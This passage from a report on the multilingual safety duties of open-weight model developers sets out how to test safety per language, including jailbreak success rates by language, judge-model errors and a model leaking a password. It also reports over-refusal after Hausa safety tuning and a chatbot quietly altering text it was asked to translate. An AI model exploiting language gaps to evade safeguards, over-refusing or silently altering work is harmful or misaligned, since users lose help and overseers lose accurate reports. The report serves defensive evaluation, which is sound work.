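The second premise needs narrowing, because anybody can download an open-weight model and test it, as Azime and colleagues did with models from several companies. But an outsider can't learn by testing whether the model's safety tuning included any Hausa, or what the developer found in its own unpublished tests. The premise is therefore true of how the developer made the model, but not of how the model behaves. It can also be false of a developer that started from somebody else's model. A university lab that adapts one of Alibaba's models knows what it added but may have no way to learn what Alibaba did before that, so each party can only be expected to know about its own work.

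Users can sometimes see the gap easily. Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages*, gave 500 harmful Hausa prompts to Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and used Google's Gemini to grade the answers. The model refused every prompt, but Gemini rated the language of 96.2% of the refusals as low quality, and the researchers found that the model often failed to engage with the Hausa prompt at all. A Hausa speaker would notice this quickly, but a buyer who sees only the 100% refusal rate could be misled.

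Fluent models are more of a worry. GPT-OSS-20B appeared able to handle Hausa, so a user had no obvious reason to distrust its answers that presented toxic products as safe. The third premise therefore gets stronger as a model's Hausa improves. A developer that makes its model more fluent in a language without doing any safety work in it owes that language's speakers more than it did before.

The fourth premise is true of the weights, but the developer can still edit the documents that go with them. If it learns of a danger a month after release, it can add a warning, though people who have already downloaded the model may never see it. The main effect of the premise is that an open-weight developer has to do most of its checking for dangers before release.

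The fifth premise fits large companies well. Alibaba (2026) advertised support for 201 languages and dialects when it released the open-weight model Qwen3.5, up from 119 in the previous series. On the model's download page, Alibaba's Qwen team describes this coverage as "enabling inclusive, worldwide deployment". Alibaba also sells access to the model through its cloud service, so it stands to profit if people around the world use it.

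A volunteer group that gives away a Hausa model may gain nothing but goodwill. The fifth premise is then false, but the group still has a duty to disclose the faults it knows about. Someone who gives away a child's car seat should say if he knows the buckle sticks, but it would be unreasonable to demand that he also pay for a crash test. Whether a developer gains from its model therefore matters mainly for the expensive duties.

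Real volunteer projects can be harder to classify. The Aya project involved 3,000 collaborators in 119 countries, and its first model covered 101 languages. But Cohere Labs, the research arm of an AI company, organised the project and released the models. The volunteers' unpaid work does not reduce what Cohere Labs owes the models' users.

### Four duties, from the cheapest to the most expensive

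**Developers should not overclaim.** People act on what a developer tells them, so it should tell them the truth. This argument doesn't require all five premises, and it applies to a volunteer as much as to Alibaba. The only downside for the developer is a less impressive announcement.

Developers more often describe language coverage vaguely than lie about it. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 31B*, an open-weight model's model card (the document that states its intended uses, tests and limits), opens by claiming "multilingual support in over 140 languages". Much further down, it claims "out-of-the-box support for 35+ languages" and describes the 140 as languages in the pre-training data. The second description is much more useful. A Hausa-speaking engineer who reads only the opening could reasonably think that Google had prepared the model for all 140-plus languages. Qwen's page goes further by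 claiming "nuanced cultural and regional understanding", which would need evidence in each of the 201 languages.

The developer should **disclose what it knows** by publishing the languages it used in safety tuning, the ones it tested, and any serious failures it found. The second and third premises support this duty because the developer has information that users need and can't get elsewhere. Peppin and colleagues, who work at Cohere and Cohere Labs, observe that listing supported languages is not even standard practice. They consider it more useful to know how much dedicated effort each language received and how the model performed in it. Google DeepMind falls short of this duty in Gemma's card, where it reports that the model produced "minimal policy violations" in safety testing but gives no figures by language in that passage.

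Disclosure takes little work because it covers only what the developer already knows, but that also limits its value. A developer that must publish every bad result but has no duty to test has an incentive not to test. A model card marked "not tested in Hausa" is honest, but it doesn't help a clinic tell a model that is safe in Hausa from one that isn't. And a warning in English on a download page may never reach a patient who reads only Hausa.

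A developer should test its model's safety in some thinly covered languages before release, even if it has no results to disclose yet. It has good reason to expect problems in these languages and can find out where they are. The best time to act is before release, because the developer can't recall the model afterward. But testing costs money, so the duty also depends on what the developer can afford and what it gains.

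The test also has to distinguish a real refusal from a failure to handle the language, which the refusal rate alone could not do in the Hausa experiment. Azime and colleagues likewise found that models often failed to help with unsafe requests because they couldn't answer adequately in the language. *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* recommends publishing a measure of comprehension with any refusal or harm rate.

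**Repair** is the most expensive duty and the least certain to succeed. *Bridging the Multilingual Safety Divide* (Banerjee, Hazra and Mukherjee, 2026) reports that safety patches made only in English often fail to carry over to low-resource languages. Safety work in the languages themselves can achieve a lot. After Cohere Labs trained its 101-language Aya model to refuse when appropriate, human experts found 78–89% fewer harmful answers to adversarial prompts.

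The Hausa experiment shows that improving a model's refusals can create new problems. Lemofouet and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 10,000 safety examples that they had machine-translated into Hausa, including 3,000 that people had corrected. The quality score of the model's refusals rose from 0.02 to 0.35 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the share of harmless questions it refused also rose, from 9.6% to 24.5%. A further round of preference tuning lowered that share to 11.0%, but the quality score fell to 0.04. No version was safe, helpful and fluent at once. The scores come from an automatic grader that may itself be weak in Hausa, but they are a reason not to assume that a developer who decides to make a model safe in a language will succeed.

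For that reason, repair has to mean a serious attempt, not a guarantee of equal safety in every language. If the attempt fails, the developer should reduce the danger in another way. It might stop listing the language as supported, advise against medical use in it, or delay the release.

### What makes the duties heavier

The first two duties hardly vary. Even a small developer whose model has few users must tell the truth about it. The duties to look for problems and repair them depend much more on circumstances.

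A developer that claims to support a language owes its speakers more, because the claim invites them to rely on the model. Alibaba named Hawaiian and Fijian among the languages it added to Qwen3.5. It should have checked the model in both languages before naming them, even though they have few speakers and the model may get little use in them.

A developer can have heavier duties to speakers of a language when it can foresee that people will use the model in that language, even if it never claimed to support it, as in the Mistral case. Hausa has far more speakers than Fijian, so a developer should expect people to try the model in Hausa.

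The severity of a possible harm mostly affects what the developer should address first. A translation that turns an antibiotic into an insecticide can kill a patient, so medicine, self-harm and incitement to violence should come before mild insults. Severe harms to third parties also matter more than a language's number of speakers suggests, because the victims may not speak it.

A developer's money and access to speakers limit what anyone can reasonably ask of it. A small team may have better access to speakers than a large one. Bayero University, one of the institutions behind the Hausa experiment, is in Kano, a mainly Hausa-speaking city. A company in California would have to find people with the same knowledge.

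Suppose a large company and a university lab each release an open-weight model, and Hausa speakers using either model get the answer that a poisonous product is safe.

| | Large company | University lab |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Languages it names | 100, including Hausa | Five, not including Hausa |
| Safety work | Tuned and tested 12 languages, not including Hausa | Tuned and tested its five |
| What it knows about Hausa use | Its own chat service receives Hausa questions every day | Nothing at the time of release |
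| Means | Hundreds of staff and a testing budget | Four researchers and a grant |

The company has failed in its easiest duty, because it lists Hausa without distinguishing it from the 12 languages it worked on. It should separate those languages from the others and state what it did for each group. It should also have tested Hausa before release, since it named the language, knew that people were using it and could afford the test. If the test had found the dangerous advice, the company would have had to try to fix the problem. Removing Hausa from the list would have been honest but not enough, because the company could see from its own records that people would keep asking questions in Hausa.

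The lab has made no false claim, but it should add a sentence saying that it did no safety work outside its five languages and that answers in other languages may be dangerous. It did not owe anyone a Hausa test before release. If a nurse in Kano reports the answer about the poisonous product, the lab then knows about a specific and severe danger, so it should publish a warning promptly and fix the fault if it can. If the lab had named Hausa as its sixth language, it would have owed a test from the start, although a smaller one than the company's.

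So the company owes far more than the poorer lab, but the Hausa speaker is in equal danger from both models and needs the same protection. The lab's lack of money excuses it from doing more, so somebody else, such as a deployer or a public funder, has to provide the rest.

### Objections and replies

No developer can test all of the world's languages, of which there are about 7,000, but that number matters less than it seems to. Peppin and colleagues put the number of languages with easily available data at around 1,500, and models are usable in fewer still. The two duties that take little effort barely grow with the number of languages, because one sentence can cover every language the developer left untested. Testing does take more work with each language, so the developer has to choose, and it can reasonably set priorities by which languages it claims to support, how likely people are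 to use the model in them, and how severe the harm could be. A company that advertises 201 languages chose that number, and it can advertise fewer if 201 is too many to test.

Under traditional common law, a person who lent a tool for free had to mention the defects he knew about but did not have to inspect it first. This seems about right for a volunteer group that gives away an open-weight model, which should disclose what it knows but has a much weaker duty to find out more. It is less convincing for a company that releases free weights to bring customers to its paid services. Pasquale (2019) notes in *Data informed duties in AI development* that other industries use contracts to deflect liability, and such a company may do the same through its licence. But a disclaimer would not help a Hausa speaker work out which answers to distrust.

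The deployer should do at least some of the testing, because it is closer to the user than the developer is. A health charity, for example, knows that its patients speak Hausa and will ask about medicines. Cooper and colleagues hold that those who make a component are responsible for stating the limits of its appropriate use, while those who use it are responsible for checking that it suits their purpose. They admit that the two responsibilities are hard to separate, but add that a model's creator may share the blame if it left the intended use vague. The charity can't plan a sensible check if it doesn't know what the developer left out.

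In the United States, a drug maker can often meet its duty to warn by warning the doctor, who knows the patient. A developer could likewise warn the charity and leave it to explain the risk in Hausa, provided the charity is competent to do so. Somebody who runs the model on her own laptop has no deployer to pass on the warning.

Deployers and adapters also cannot easily fix what the developer missed. Azime and colleagues tested whether guard models could tell safe prompts from unsafe ones in African languages, and nearly half of the models scored 53.1% or lower on a measure where guessing would score about 50%. *BYOL* (2026), which describes a method for adapting models to new languages, used model merging to keep the original model's English-aligned safety behaviour, but warns that merging alone is unlikely to guarantee safety across languages.

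Publishing a list of weak languages could help attackers. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) acknowledges this risk in its ethics statement, so it concentrates on aggregate results and publishes no usable attack examples. That is a sensible precaution for developers too. But a determined attacker can already translate a harmful request and try it, so a statement that Hausa is untested gives him little. It would be much more useful to a deployer choosing a model for a clinic.

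The objection to disclosure is stronger when the developer has found a specific, severe weakness, such as a model helping with weapons when asked in one language. Security researchers usually report a software flaw privately and give its maker time to fix it before they publish. With open weights, a fix never reaches many of the existing copies, so delaying publication helps less. The developer might reasonably publish a general warning about the language and withhold the details. It is better, though, to find the weakness before release, when the developer can keep it secret and fix it before anyone downloads the model.

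### The incentive to list fewer languages

Strict duties might lead developers to name fewer languages without making their models safer in any language. If naming a language created a duty to test it, the company with 100 languages could avoid 88 tests by deleting 88 names from a web page. The weights would not change, so the model would still give the same answer about the poisonous product in Hausa.

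Some shortening of language lists would be good. If Gemma's card had opened with the 35 languages instead of the 140, readers would have had a better idea of what Google had prepared the model for. But a health ministry may rule out the best available model because the ministry's language is missing from the list. And once a language is dropped from the list, nobody at the company has a reason to improve the model's performance in it.

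A partial solution is to base the duty to test on foreseeable use as well as on the languages a developer claims to support. A developer that knew many people used its model in Hausa would then have to test it in Hausa, even if it left Hausa off its list. Open-weight developers can't see conversations on other people's machines, but the largest often see many conversations elsewhere. Alibaba, for instance, offers Qwen3.5 through its own chat service and cloud platform, so it should be able to estimate which languages people use there. It can also look for versions of its models that other people have adapted for particular languages and published. A university lab usually has much less evidence of how people use its models, and it would owe less testing anyway.

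Developers could also change what a language list means by giving each language a status: tested for safety, present but untested, or tested with poor results. Regulators and buyers would then have to avoid punishing bad results more than missing ones. If a company publishes a 30% unsafe-response rate in Hausa and loses a contract to a rival that never tested, other developers will learn not to test in Hausa.

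None of this removes the incentive completely. Use is hard to prove, so a developer that wants to avoid testing can often say it didn't know. It could also filter Hausa out of the training text, or decide that releasing the weights isn't worth the trouble. Either choice would protect Hausa speakers from the model's bad advice, but would also leave them without its help. This is a good reason to keep expensive duties in proportion to the developer's means, but not to drop the easy ones, because a developer is unlikely to abandon a release to avoid writing two honest paragraphs of disclosure.

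A flawed model may still be better than none. Someone with no doctor within a day's travel may reasonably prefer a model that is often right about medicine to having nobody to ask. That is a good reason not to make repair a condition of every release. But whether the model is better than nothing depends on the task, how often the model fails and what else the person could do. Users can't weigh these things if the developer has told them nothing, which strengthens the case for testing and disclosure. The argument also covers only risks that users take for themselves. If the model writes incitement in Hausa against a user's neighbours, those neighbours are harmed for someone else's benefit.

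### Coverage and control

So far, the developer has decided what to test and what counts as harm. Olofsson (2026) argues in *The Multilingual AI Gap Is Not Closing. It Is Being Rebranded* that this is the real problem. She calls adding languages without transferring any power "performative multilingualism" and wants communities to have authority over how others collect, use and share their language data. She points to Masakhane, a network of more than 2,000 African researchers, whose principles include letting communities decide what data represents them and keep ownership of it.

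Even someone with no interest in power has a practical reason to take this view seriously, because a developer can't fulfil its duty to find out if it doesn't know what to look for. *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All* (Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of tuberculosis, which is common in India and much rarer in parts of the West. A health test translated from English might leave out the questions about symptoms and care that Indian users have. The paper contrasts this with Samiksha, a set of tests that Microsoft and the Collective Intelligence Project built with Indian community health workers, who told them which words people use and how long they like answers to be.

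Even good tests vary widely in how much influence they give speakers. For *AfriGuard*, the American model Grok 3 wrote the scenarios and prompts in English. Native speakers then judged whether the scenarios were realistic, labelled the prompts and corrected the translations. They could reject a bad scenario, but they didn't choose which scenarios to start from. Olofsson reports that 155 experts in six countries wrote the queries themselves for UbuntuGuard, another African benchmark, which gave them a better chance of raising a danger that no outsider had imagined.

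The choice of harm categories matters just as much, and even researchers close to a community can't settle on their own which harms it should worry about. Lemofouet and colleagues built their Hausa data from an English collection and dropped four categories that they considered Western or not salient locally: privacy violations, copyright, white-collar crime and animal abuse. Most of the team worked at African institutions, but a woman in Kano whose relatives read her messages might still want privacy violations included.

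That example also shows why giving speakers control is difficult. Hausa speakers live in several countries and disagree with each other, and it is not obvious who may decide for all of them. Peppin and colleagues note that a few annotators often produce most of the data for a language, so one person's views can end up representing millions of speakers. A local authority with a veto might use it to suppress information that a minority needs. Cooper and colleagues warn that when users help design a system, the company can later blame them for the harm they suffer.

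These difficulties are a reason not to give any single body a veto over release, but developers can still give speakers a say in which harms a test covers and pay them to write it rather than only to check it. Bhatia and colleagues also want developers to publish the detailed results and tell communities what they changed in response. The developer remains responsible for releasing the model, because the speakers who wrote the test did not decide to release it.

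## Testing safety language by language

To find out whether a model is safe in Hausa, a developer first has to decide that the language is worth testing. It then has to choose which harms to test, obtain prompts, check the translations, collect the model's answers, judge them and work out the rates. A careless choice at any of these steps can shift the result by more than the gap between languages that the developer wants to measure.

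Singapore's AI safety institute led a large public trial of the whole procedure, with government bodies from Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya, South Korea and the United Kingdom. The group tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B, in English and nine other languages: Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Korean, Malay, Mandarin, Swahili and Telugu (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026, *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*). Both models date from 2024, so their scores matter less now than what the group learned about testing.

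### Choosing languages

Developers should include English in every test, because otherwise they can't tell whether an unsafe answer in Hausa reflects a problem specific to Hausa or a general weakness in the model. Supported languages should come next, since the developer has invited people to rely on the model in them. The rest of the budget should go to languages the model barely covers.

The number of speakers gives a rough idea of how many people a failure could reach. Telugu is the world's 18th most spoken language, yet the Canadian team in the joint exercise found no large model whose developer listed it as supported. Expected use is a better guide if the developer has evidence of it, such as logs from its own chat service.

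Fluency matters because people trust answers that read well. A native speaker can check it in an afternoon by asking the model 30 everyday questions. If the answers are gibberish, a warning may do more good than a full safety test. A language should be among the first to be tested if the model answers fluently in it but the developer did no safety tuning for it.

Developers can use language families to spread out their tests, since Migone found that failures cluster in some families. A developer that tests only Hindi, Bengali and Nepali, which are related, learns nothing about Yoruba. But *IndicSafe* found low agreement between Indian languages, so one language can't stand in for its relatives. A language in which an earlier version of the model did badly is also worth retesting.

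The joint exercise also had to use languages that the institutes' own staff spoke. Most developers will face the same constraint, which excludes every language that nobody on the team knows. One remedy is to choose one or two of the test languages at random from those the model can write. The other test languages tend to be ones that somebody already had a reason to worry about, so their results are a poor guide to how the model does in the languages left untested.

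### Choosing harms

The joint exercise covered privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and jailbreaking (attempts to get round a model's safeguards). It used existing prompt sets, taking 400 prompts from the industry consortium MLCommons and 48 from the Japanese set AnswerCarefully, and adapting 251 jailbreaking prompts from a set by Meta. Established categories have published definitions and let a developer compare its results with other people's, but they also reflect the priorities of whoever drew them up. None of the five categories concerned suicide or medical advice, so a perfect score in Telugu would not have shown that the models were safe for a patient.

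Speakers of a language may identify harms that the standard lists lack. In *Evaluating Multilingual Safety Benchmarks for Low-Resource Languages in the Majority World*, Mustafa and Wu (2026) cite IndoSafety, an Indonesian benchmark (a standard test) with seven local categories, including regional separatism and misinterpretations of Pancasila, the state philosophy. But developers shouldn't adopt every local category without thinking, because people within a country may disagree about what is harmful. An official in Jakarta and an activist in Papua, for example, may disagree about whether it is wrong for a model to discuss separatism.

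A sensible compromise is to test a few severe harms in every language and add the local harms that speakers consider most dangerous. The list has to stay short because 200 prompts spread over 20 categories leave only ten per category, and one unsafe answer then moves a category's rate by ten percentage points.

Developers should report results for plain requests and jailbreaking prompts separately. Jailbreaking made up 251 of the 699 English prompts in the joint exercise, or 36%, so a pooled score would depend heavily on how many jailbreaking prompts the testers included. The test also needs harmless prompts to measure over-refusal. Some should sound alarming, like a student's question about a massacre. Others should be ordinary requests with high stakes, such as how to take a medicine, and someone with medical training should check the medical answers for accuracy.

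### Translated prompts or native ones

Translating one set of English prompts into every language makes the results comparable. If a model refuses a request in English but fulfils it in Swahili, the difference must come from the language, the translation or chance. A developer also needs matched prompts to calculate the bypass rate, which counts only the prompts that the model handles safely in English.

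Prompts that native speakers write themselves are closer than translated prompts to what people would really ask. Mustafa and Wu report that in IndoSafety, models that looked safe in formal Indonesian gave unsafe answers at substantially higher rates in colloquial Indonesian, Javanese, Sundanese and Minangkabau. A translator working from a written English prompt will usually produce the formal version. The Canadian team in the joint exercise had the same worry about its Farsi prompts, because spoken and written Farsi differ a great deal.

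Other evidence for native prompts is inconclusive. FLAMES, a Chinese benchmark built partly around Chinese values such as harmony, drew unsafe answers from ChatGPT 53% of the time, compared with 1.6% and 3.1% for two other benchmarks. Mustafa and Wu take this as a sign that models can pass translated tests and fail culturally grounded ones. But all three benchmarks are in Chinese, and the other two use simpler prompts without FLAMES's adversarial framing, so the difference may have little to do with translation or culture.

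Native prompts take a lot of work to collect and are hard to compare across languages. AfriHate, a collection of about 75,000 items in 15 African languages, took more than 20 institutions to build. If a model gives unsafe answers to 10% of native Hausa prompts and 5% of native Yoruba ones, the Hausa prompts may simply be harder. Even a large group of prompt writers can come mostly from one country. The Arabic benchmark AraSafe used prompts written by 110 people from eight countries, but about two-thirds of them were from Egypt.

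The best plan is to test with both translated and native prompts and to keep the results separate. A developer might translate 200 harmful prompts into every language it tests and ask speakers of each language to write another 100. The translated set shows where the model is weaker than in English, and the native set is more likely to reveal dangers the developer hadn't thought of. A developer that can afford only one set should use translated prompts if it is deciding which languages to work on, and native prompts if it is deciding whether the model is fit for a particular setting, such as a clinic in Kano.

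### How little test material exists

Developers will find few ready-made safety tests for languages their model barely covers. *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World* (Uppadhyay, Beniwal and colleagues, 2026), a study for Microsoft Research India, audited 51 multilingual benchmarks containing 242 datasets and 219 languages. It counted each language in each dataset as one row and found only about 25 rows on safety or toxicity, almost all in better-resourced languages. Across all subjects, 56% of the rows were translations from English. The Ge'ez script, used for Tigrinya and Amharic, appeared in three benchmarks at most.

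The audit reports that 36% of languages appear in only one dataset, but it also gives their number as 48, which is 22% of 219. Its 25 safety rows also leave out some existing datasets. Onuoha and colleagues found 25 language slices in Hausa, Swahili and French alone because they searched specifically for safety datasets, while the Microsoft team mostly examined general benchmarks. A developer that runs only the well-known multilingual benchmarks will therefore test almost no safety, but can find some safety datasets by searching further.

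Mustafa and Wu searched for safety material, and 27 of the 37 benchmarks they reviewed were about safety. Only seven of those 27 focused on low-resource languages, compared with nine of the ten benchmarks of general ability, so the people and methods for this kind of work exist. Eighteen of the safety benchmarks made no allowance for dialects or for speakers who mix languages, and only five measured over-refusal systematically. Mustafa and Wu also graded each benchmark from 0 to 2 on nine qualities, but these grades are rough. When the second author regraded 12 benchmarks without seeing the first author's grades, the two sets matched exactly only 51% of the time.

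A dataset may be unusable even if it covers the right language and harm. Onuoha and colleagues recorded 31 facts about each of their slices and graded six types of gap.

| Type of gap | Hausa | Swahili | French |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Provenance (who wrote the text, and in which language) | Severe | Moderate | Mild |
| Agreement between annotators | Mixed | Severe | Moderate |
| Access and licensing | Severe | Moderate | Mild |
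| Harm categories missing | Severe | Moderate | Mild |
| Same text reused in several datasets | Mild | Severe | Mild |
| Translation quality, measured in one shared pipeline | Partly below standard | Well above standard | Not measured |

The access gap is easy to overlook because a dataset can have a paper, a web page and a download link even when most of its data is missing. The TukaBench paper describes 986 Hausa prompts, but the researchers found 300 in the release. Another project advertised 17,150 annotated Nigerian tweets, but the folder that was supposed to contain them did not exist.

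Reusing data across datasets makes a language look better served than it is. One Swahili collection has 101,014 items, but its creators built it by merging three older datasets, and tweets from the same pool appear in four of the audited datasets. Passing two tests that draw on the same sources is therefore weaker evidence than passing two independent tests.

Only six of the 25 slices had figures for agreement between annotators in the language itself. The lowest was 0.13, barely better than chance, for Kenyan passages in a hate-speech dataset that was otherwise built with unusual care. Onuoha and colleagues suspect that the scale, which was designed for several countries, drew distinctions that Kenyans don't make, and that the trained local annotators were not at fault.

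Provenance and access worsened steadily from French to Swahili to Hausa, but the other gaps did not simply grow as a language's resources shrank. Swahili had native material on misinformation, thanks to a project about an election, while French had none. For Hausa, the researchers found nothing on self-harm, not even in translation. Their search was not exhaustive (it missed AfriGuard, for example), and one person graded each slice, but a developer planning a Hausa test should expect to commission its self-harm prompts.

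Another weakness of public prompts is that the model may have been trained on them. Uppadhyay and colleagues looked for signs of this in seven recent models by comparing their scores on original test items and on paraphrases. They found such signs in 67.9% of the model-language pairs for an older paraphrase-detection test, but in none for MILU, a newer Indian benchmark. These tests measured ability rather than safety. In a safety test, a model might refuse the published prompts because it was trained on them, or on their English originals, but still answer similar requests. A developer should therefore keep some of its native prompts private.

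### Checking the translations

In the joint exercise, one English prompt asked the model to "forge" someone's handwriting, but the Malay version used *menyalin*, which just means to copy, so a model that helped with the Malay request had not necessarily failed. LinguaSafe, another benchmark in Mustafa and Wu's review, started with errors in 71% of its Bengali translations and 36% of its Malay ones. After a language model rewrote the translations and people corrected them, the error rates fell to 12% and 3%.

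The translator can also be a safety-tuned model. According to Mustafa and Wu, SafetyBench switched to an ordinary translation service because ChatGPT refused to translate some unsafe material and quietly altered other parts.

Rules that keep translations consistent can make them less natural. Translators in the joint exercise had to leave names, computer code and many technical terms in English. This put English words in the middle of right-to-left Farsi sentences, and the Canadian team could not tell how much the mixture affected the answers. Some prompts also stopped being harmful when judged under another country's law. One asked for copyrighted poetry, but the reviewers applied Canadian law, under which T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* had been out of copyright since 2016.

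A single quality score for a language can hide a bad batch. In the shared pipeline that Onuoha and colleagues examined, the Hausa policy documents scored 66.37, below the pass mark of 70, while the Hausa conversations scored 93.31, about as well as the Swahili material. The team behind the pipeline released the policy documents anyway. It had given both languages the same human check, one native speaker reading 20 pairs of texts, but that did not bring the Hausa documents up to standard.

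If a set has only a few hundred prompts, a native speaker who did not translate them can read every one. That person should check whether each prompt still means the same thing, whether it is still harmful (or still harmless), and whether anyone would phrase it that way. If a prompt can't be fixed in Hausa, the developer should also leave it out of the English results when comparing the two languages, so that both rates cover the same requests.

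### Generating the answers

The developer should test the weights that people will download, without the guard model or other filters that protect its own chat service. It can then repeat the test with the guard model switched on and report that result separately. It should use the same settings in every language.

One run per prompt is weak evidence because answers vary between runs. The joint exercise compared three runs in English and two in Japanese, found them consistent enough, and used a single run for its results. Vij and colleagues recommend several runs for every language in future. Extra runs show how stable the answers are, but they don't replace extra prompts, since running 200 prompts five times still tests only 200 requests.

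Models may also answer in the wrong language, as they often did in the joint exercise. One model answered half of the Cantonese prompts entirely in English and another 42% entirely in Mandarin. More than 75% of one model's answers to Telugu prompts were in English, and so were 62% of the answers in one part of the Japanese test. An English refusal to a Telugu speaker may count as safe, but it doesn't help someone who can't read English, and it is weak evidence of what the model would write in Telugu.

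Singapore's reviewers suggested adding a sentence to each Malay prompt asking for an answer in Malay. This would give testers more Malay to judge, but most users wouldn't think to add that request, so the test would cover a situation that rarely occurs. It is better to keep the original prompts for the main test and record the language of each answer. If most answers are in English, a second run with the added sentence can show what the model does when users ask for Malay.

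### What the joint exercise found about safeguards

Vij and colleagues call an answer acceptable if it is relevant and does not enable harm. Human reviewers judged an average of 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable, and 73.7% of the other's. Vij and colleagues do not say which model got which score. Most languages scored slightly lower than English, and all were within about 10 to 15% of it. The gap between the two models was therefore about as large as the gap between English and the weakest languages. In Swahili, the models differed by up to 31 percentage points within a single category of harm.

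Jailbreaking was the weakest category. In Japanese, Korean and Swahili, at least one model gave acceptable answers only about half the time. In Japan's own results, attacks on one model succeeded in 63.7% of cases in Japanese and 26.3% in English. For the other model, the figures were 33% and 23%. Some Korean jailbreaking prompts had different results from English because the answers themselves differed. Among these, 98 attacks succeeded only in Korean and 29 only in English.

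Results for plain requests were more mixed. The Canadian team compared 496 pairs of English and Farsi answers and found 21 in which only the English answer was acceptable. Many of those 21 Farsi answers were mostly safe but contained one bad detail, such as advice to confront a neighbour who was making illegal guns. The models were no more likely to fail in Cantonese than in English. Privacy was a weak point in English, where acceptability was about 8% lower than in the best other language for one model and about 14% lower for the other.

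Models often opened with a warning and then gave some of the harmful help anyway. Reviewers reported this in Cantonese, Malay, Mandarin, Swahili and Telugu, and it also happened in English. When the models did refuse, they usually gave reasons or suggested a legal alternative. Refusals in Farsi were milder. For example, when asked about denying girls an education, a model condemned the idea in English but in Farsi only noted that girls could benefit from schooling. The reviewers' guidelines required them to mark both answers acceptable.

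These results probably overstate how well the models did in the weaker languages. The Telugu reviewer marked many answers harmless because they were irrelevant to the question, and wondered whether irrelevant answers might themselves be dangerous. The reviewer also noted that the models almost never replied that they didn't understand Telugu, which would often have been the safest response. The results are also only roughly comparable across languages, because the Cantonese and Farsi reviewers used only part of the prompt set, without the jailbreaking prompts, and some languages had a single reviewer.

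### Human judges and machine judges

A language model can label thousands of answers in the time a person takes to read a few dozen, and it spares people from reading abusive material for days. In the joint exercise, a third model judged every answer, and then speakers of each language did the same. The model and the speakers disagreed on more than 5% of labels in six of the ten languages, most often in Japanese (18.9%), Telugu (15.0%) and Mandarin (10.6%).

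A developer can't tell from an overall disagreement rate how many unsafe answers the judge missed. The Japanese team published enough detail to calculate that number for the 400 MLCommons prompts.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unacceptable answers, according to people | 81 (20%) | 30 (7.5%) |
| Of those, how many the judge caught | 41 (51%) | 11 (37%) |
| Rate a developer would report from the judge alone | 10% | 3% |

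For Model 2, the judge and the reviewers disagreed about acceptability in only 19 of 400 cases (under 5%), but all 19 were unacceptable answers that the judge had passed. The judge never flagged an answer that the reviewers accepted, though this may be partly because the reviewers could see its verdict before giving their own.

The most common cause of disagreement was answers that began with a warning and then helped anyway. The judge tended to accept the warning as sufficient. It also made stranger mistakes. In a French test, a model that was supposed to keep a password secret revealed it by saying that the password was not "Delta012". The judge decided that the model had kept the secret, and cited as evidence a sentence the model had not written. In another case, the judge accepted an English ballad about a gunslinger named Caleb who defends his town with illegal ammunition, but rejected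 the Farsi version, in which the hero had an Afghan name.

The judge's errors also differed by language. In Farsi, it missed refusals unless they came at the start of the answer, while in Swahili it counted significantly more answers as refusals than the human reviewers did. In French, its acceptability ratings matched people's 97% of the time. A developer therefore can't assume that a judge's accuracy in French will hold in Farsi.

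Guard models used as judges can fail almost completely in a new language. Mustafa and Wu cite a Singaporean benchmark on which the guard model WildGuard scored 78.89% in Singlish, the local English-based creole, and 2.32% in Tamil, on a measure that combines missed harms and false alarms. Onuoha and colleagues note that TukaBench's machine judge agreed with people only 69.4% of the time in Hausa. Translating the answers into English first doesn't reliably solve the problem, because a translation error can make dangerous medical advice appear sound.

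Human reviewers make mistakes too. Four Korean reviewers often disagreed with one another, and sometimes changed their own labels when they reread an answer. Two people should therefore label each answer separately, without knowing which model wrote it or how a machine judge labeled it, and a third should settle any disagreements. They also need more than two labels, so that a nonsensical answer doesn't count as a good one. Four are enough: "unsafe", "safe and relevant", "refusal" and "unintelligible or off-topic".

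Human judging is affordable at this scale. Suppose a developer has 300 answers in Hausa, 200 to harmful prompts and 100 to harmless ones. If two reviewers each spend two minutes on every answer, the work takes 20 hours. Professionals who adapted prompts for RTP-LX, a benchmark in 28 languages, earned between $19 and $54 an hour, according to Mustafa and Wu. At those rates, the reviewing would cost between $380 and $1,080. Judging answers to another 100 natively written prompts would add under seven hours. Recruiting the reviewers, training them and settling disagreements would add to the cost, but a company that can train a large model can afford this for quite a few languages.

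A machine judge makes sense for tests with thousands of answers, but people should check every answer it flags and a random sample of those it passes. If they check only the flagged answers, they will correct its false alarms without finding the unsafe answers it missed.

### Turning the labels into rates

Developers should avoid averaging safety results across languages. If a model's unsafe-response rate is 2% in nine languages and 40% in the tenth, the average is 5.8%. A buyer would probably read that as a slight weakness everywhere, although the model is reasonably safe in nine languages and dangerous in one.

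Each rate also needs an interval, because another set of prompts of the same kind would have given a somewhat different result. Suppose 12 of 200 harmful prompts in Hausa draw unsafe answers. The observed rate $\hat{p}$ is 6%. A standard formula, the Wilson interval, gives the range of underlying rates that are reasonably compatible with it:

$$\frac{\hat{p} + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

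Here $n$ is the number of prompts and $z$ is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With 12 unsafe answers to 200 prompts, the interval runs from about 3.5% to 10.2%. The developer can rule out a rate of 20%, but can't tell whether the rate is nearer 4% or 10%.

Results from small test sets are much less certain. A model that gives no unsafe answers to 50 prompts could still have an unsafe-answer rate of about 7%. The West African benchmark *LSR* has only 14 prompts per language, and Onuoha and colleagues report refusal rates on it of around 90% in English and 40% in Hausa. Six refusals out of 14 would give an interval from 21% to 67%. The 40% is therefore a very rough estimate, but the gap is large enough to justify investigating Hausa.

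The interval allows for chance in the choice of prompts. It doesn't allow for a bad judge. If people have checked enough of the judge's work, the developer can correct for its errors with two figures: its *sensitivity*, the share of unsafe answers it catches, and its *specificity*, the share of safe answers it correctly passes. The judge's observed rate consists of the unsafe answers it caught plus its false alarms, so the true rate is

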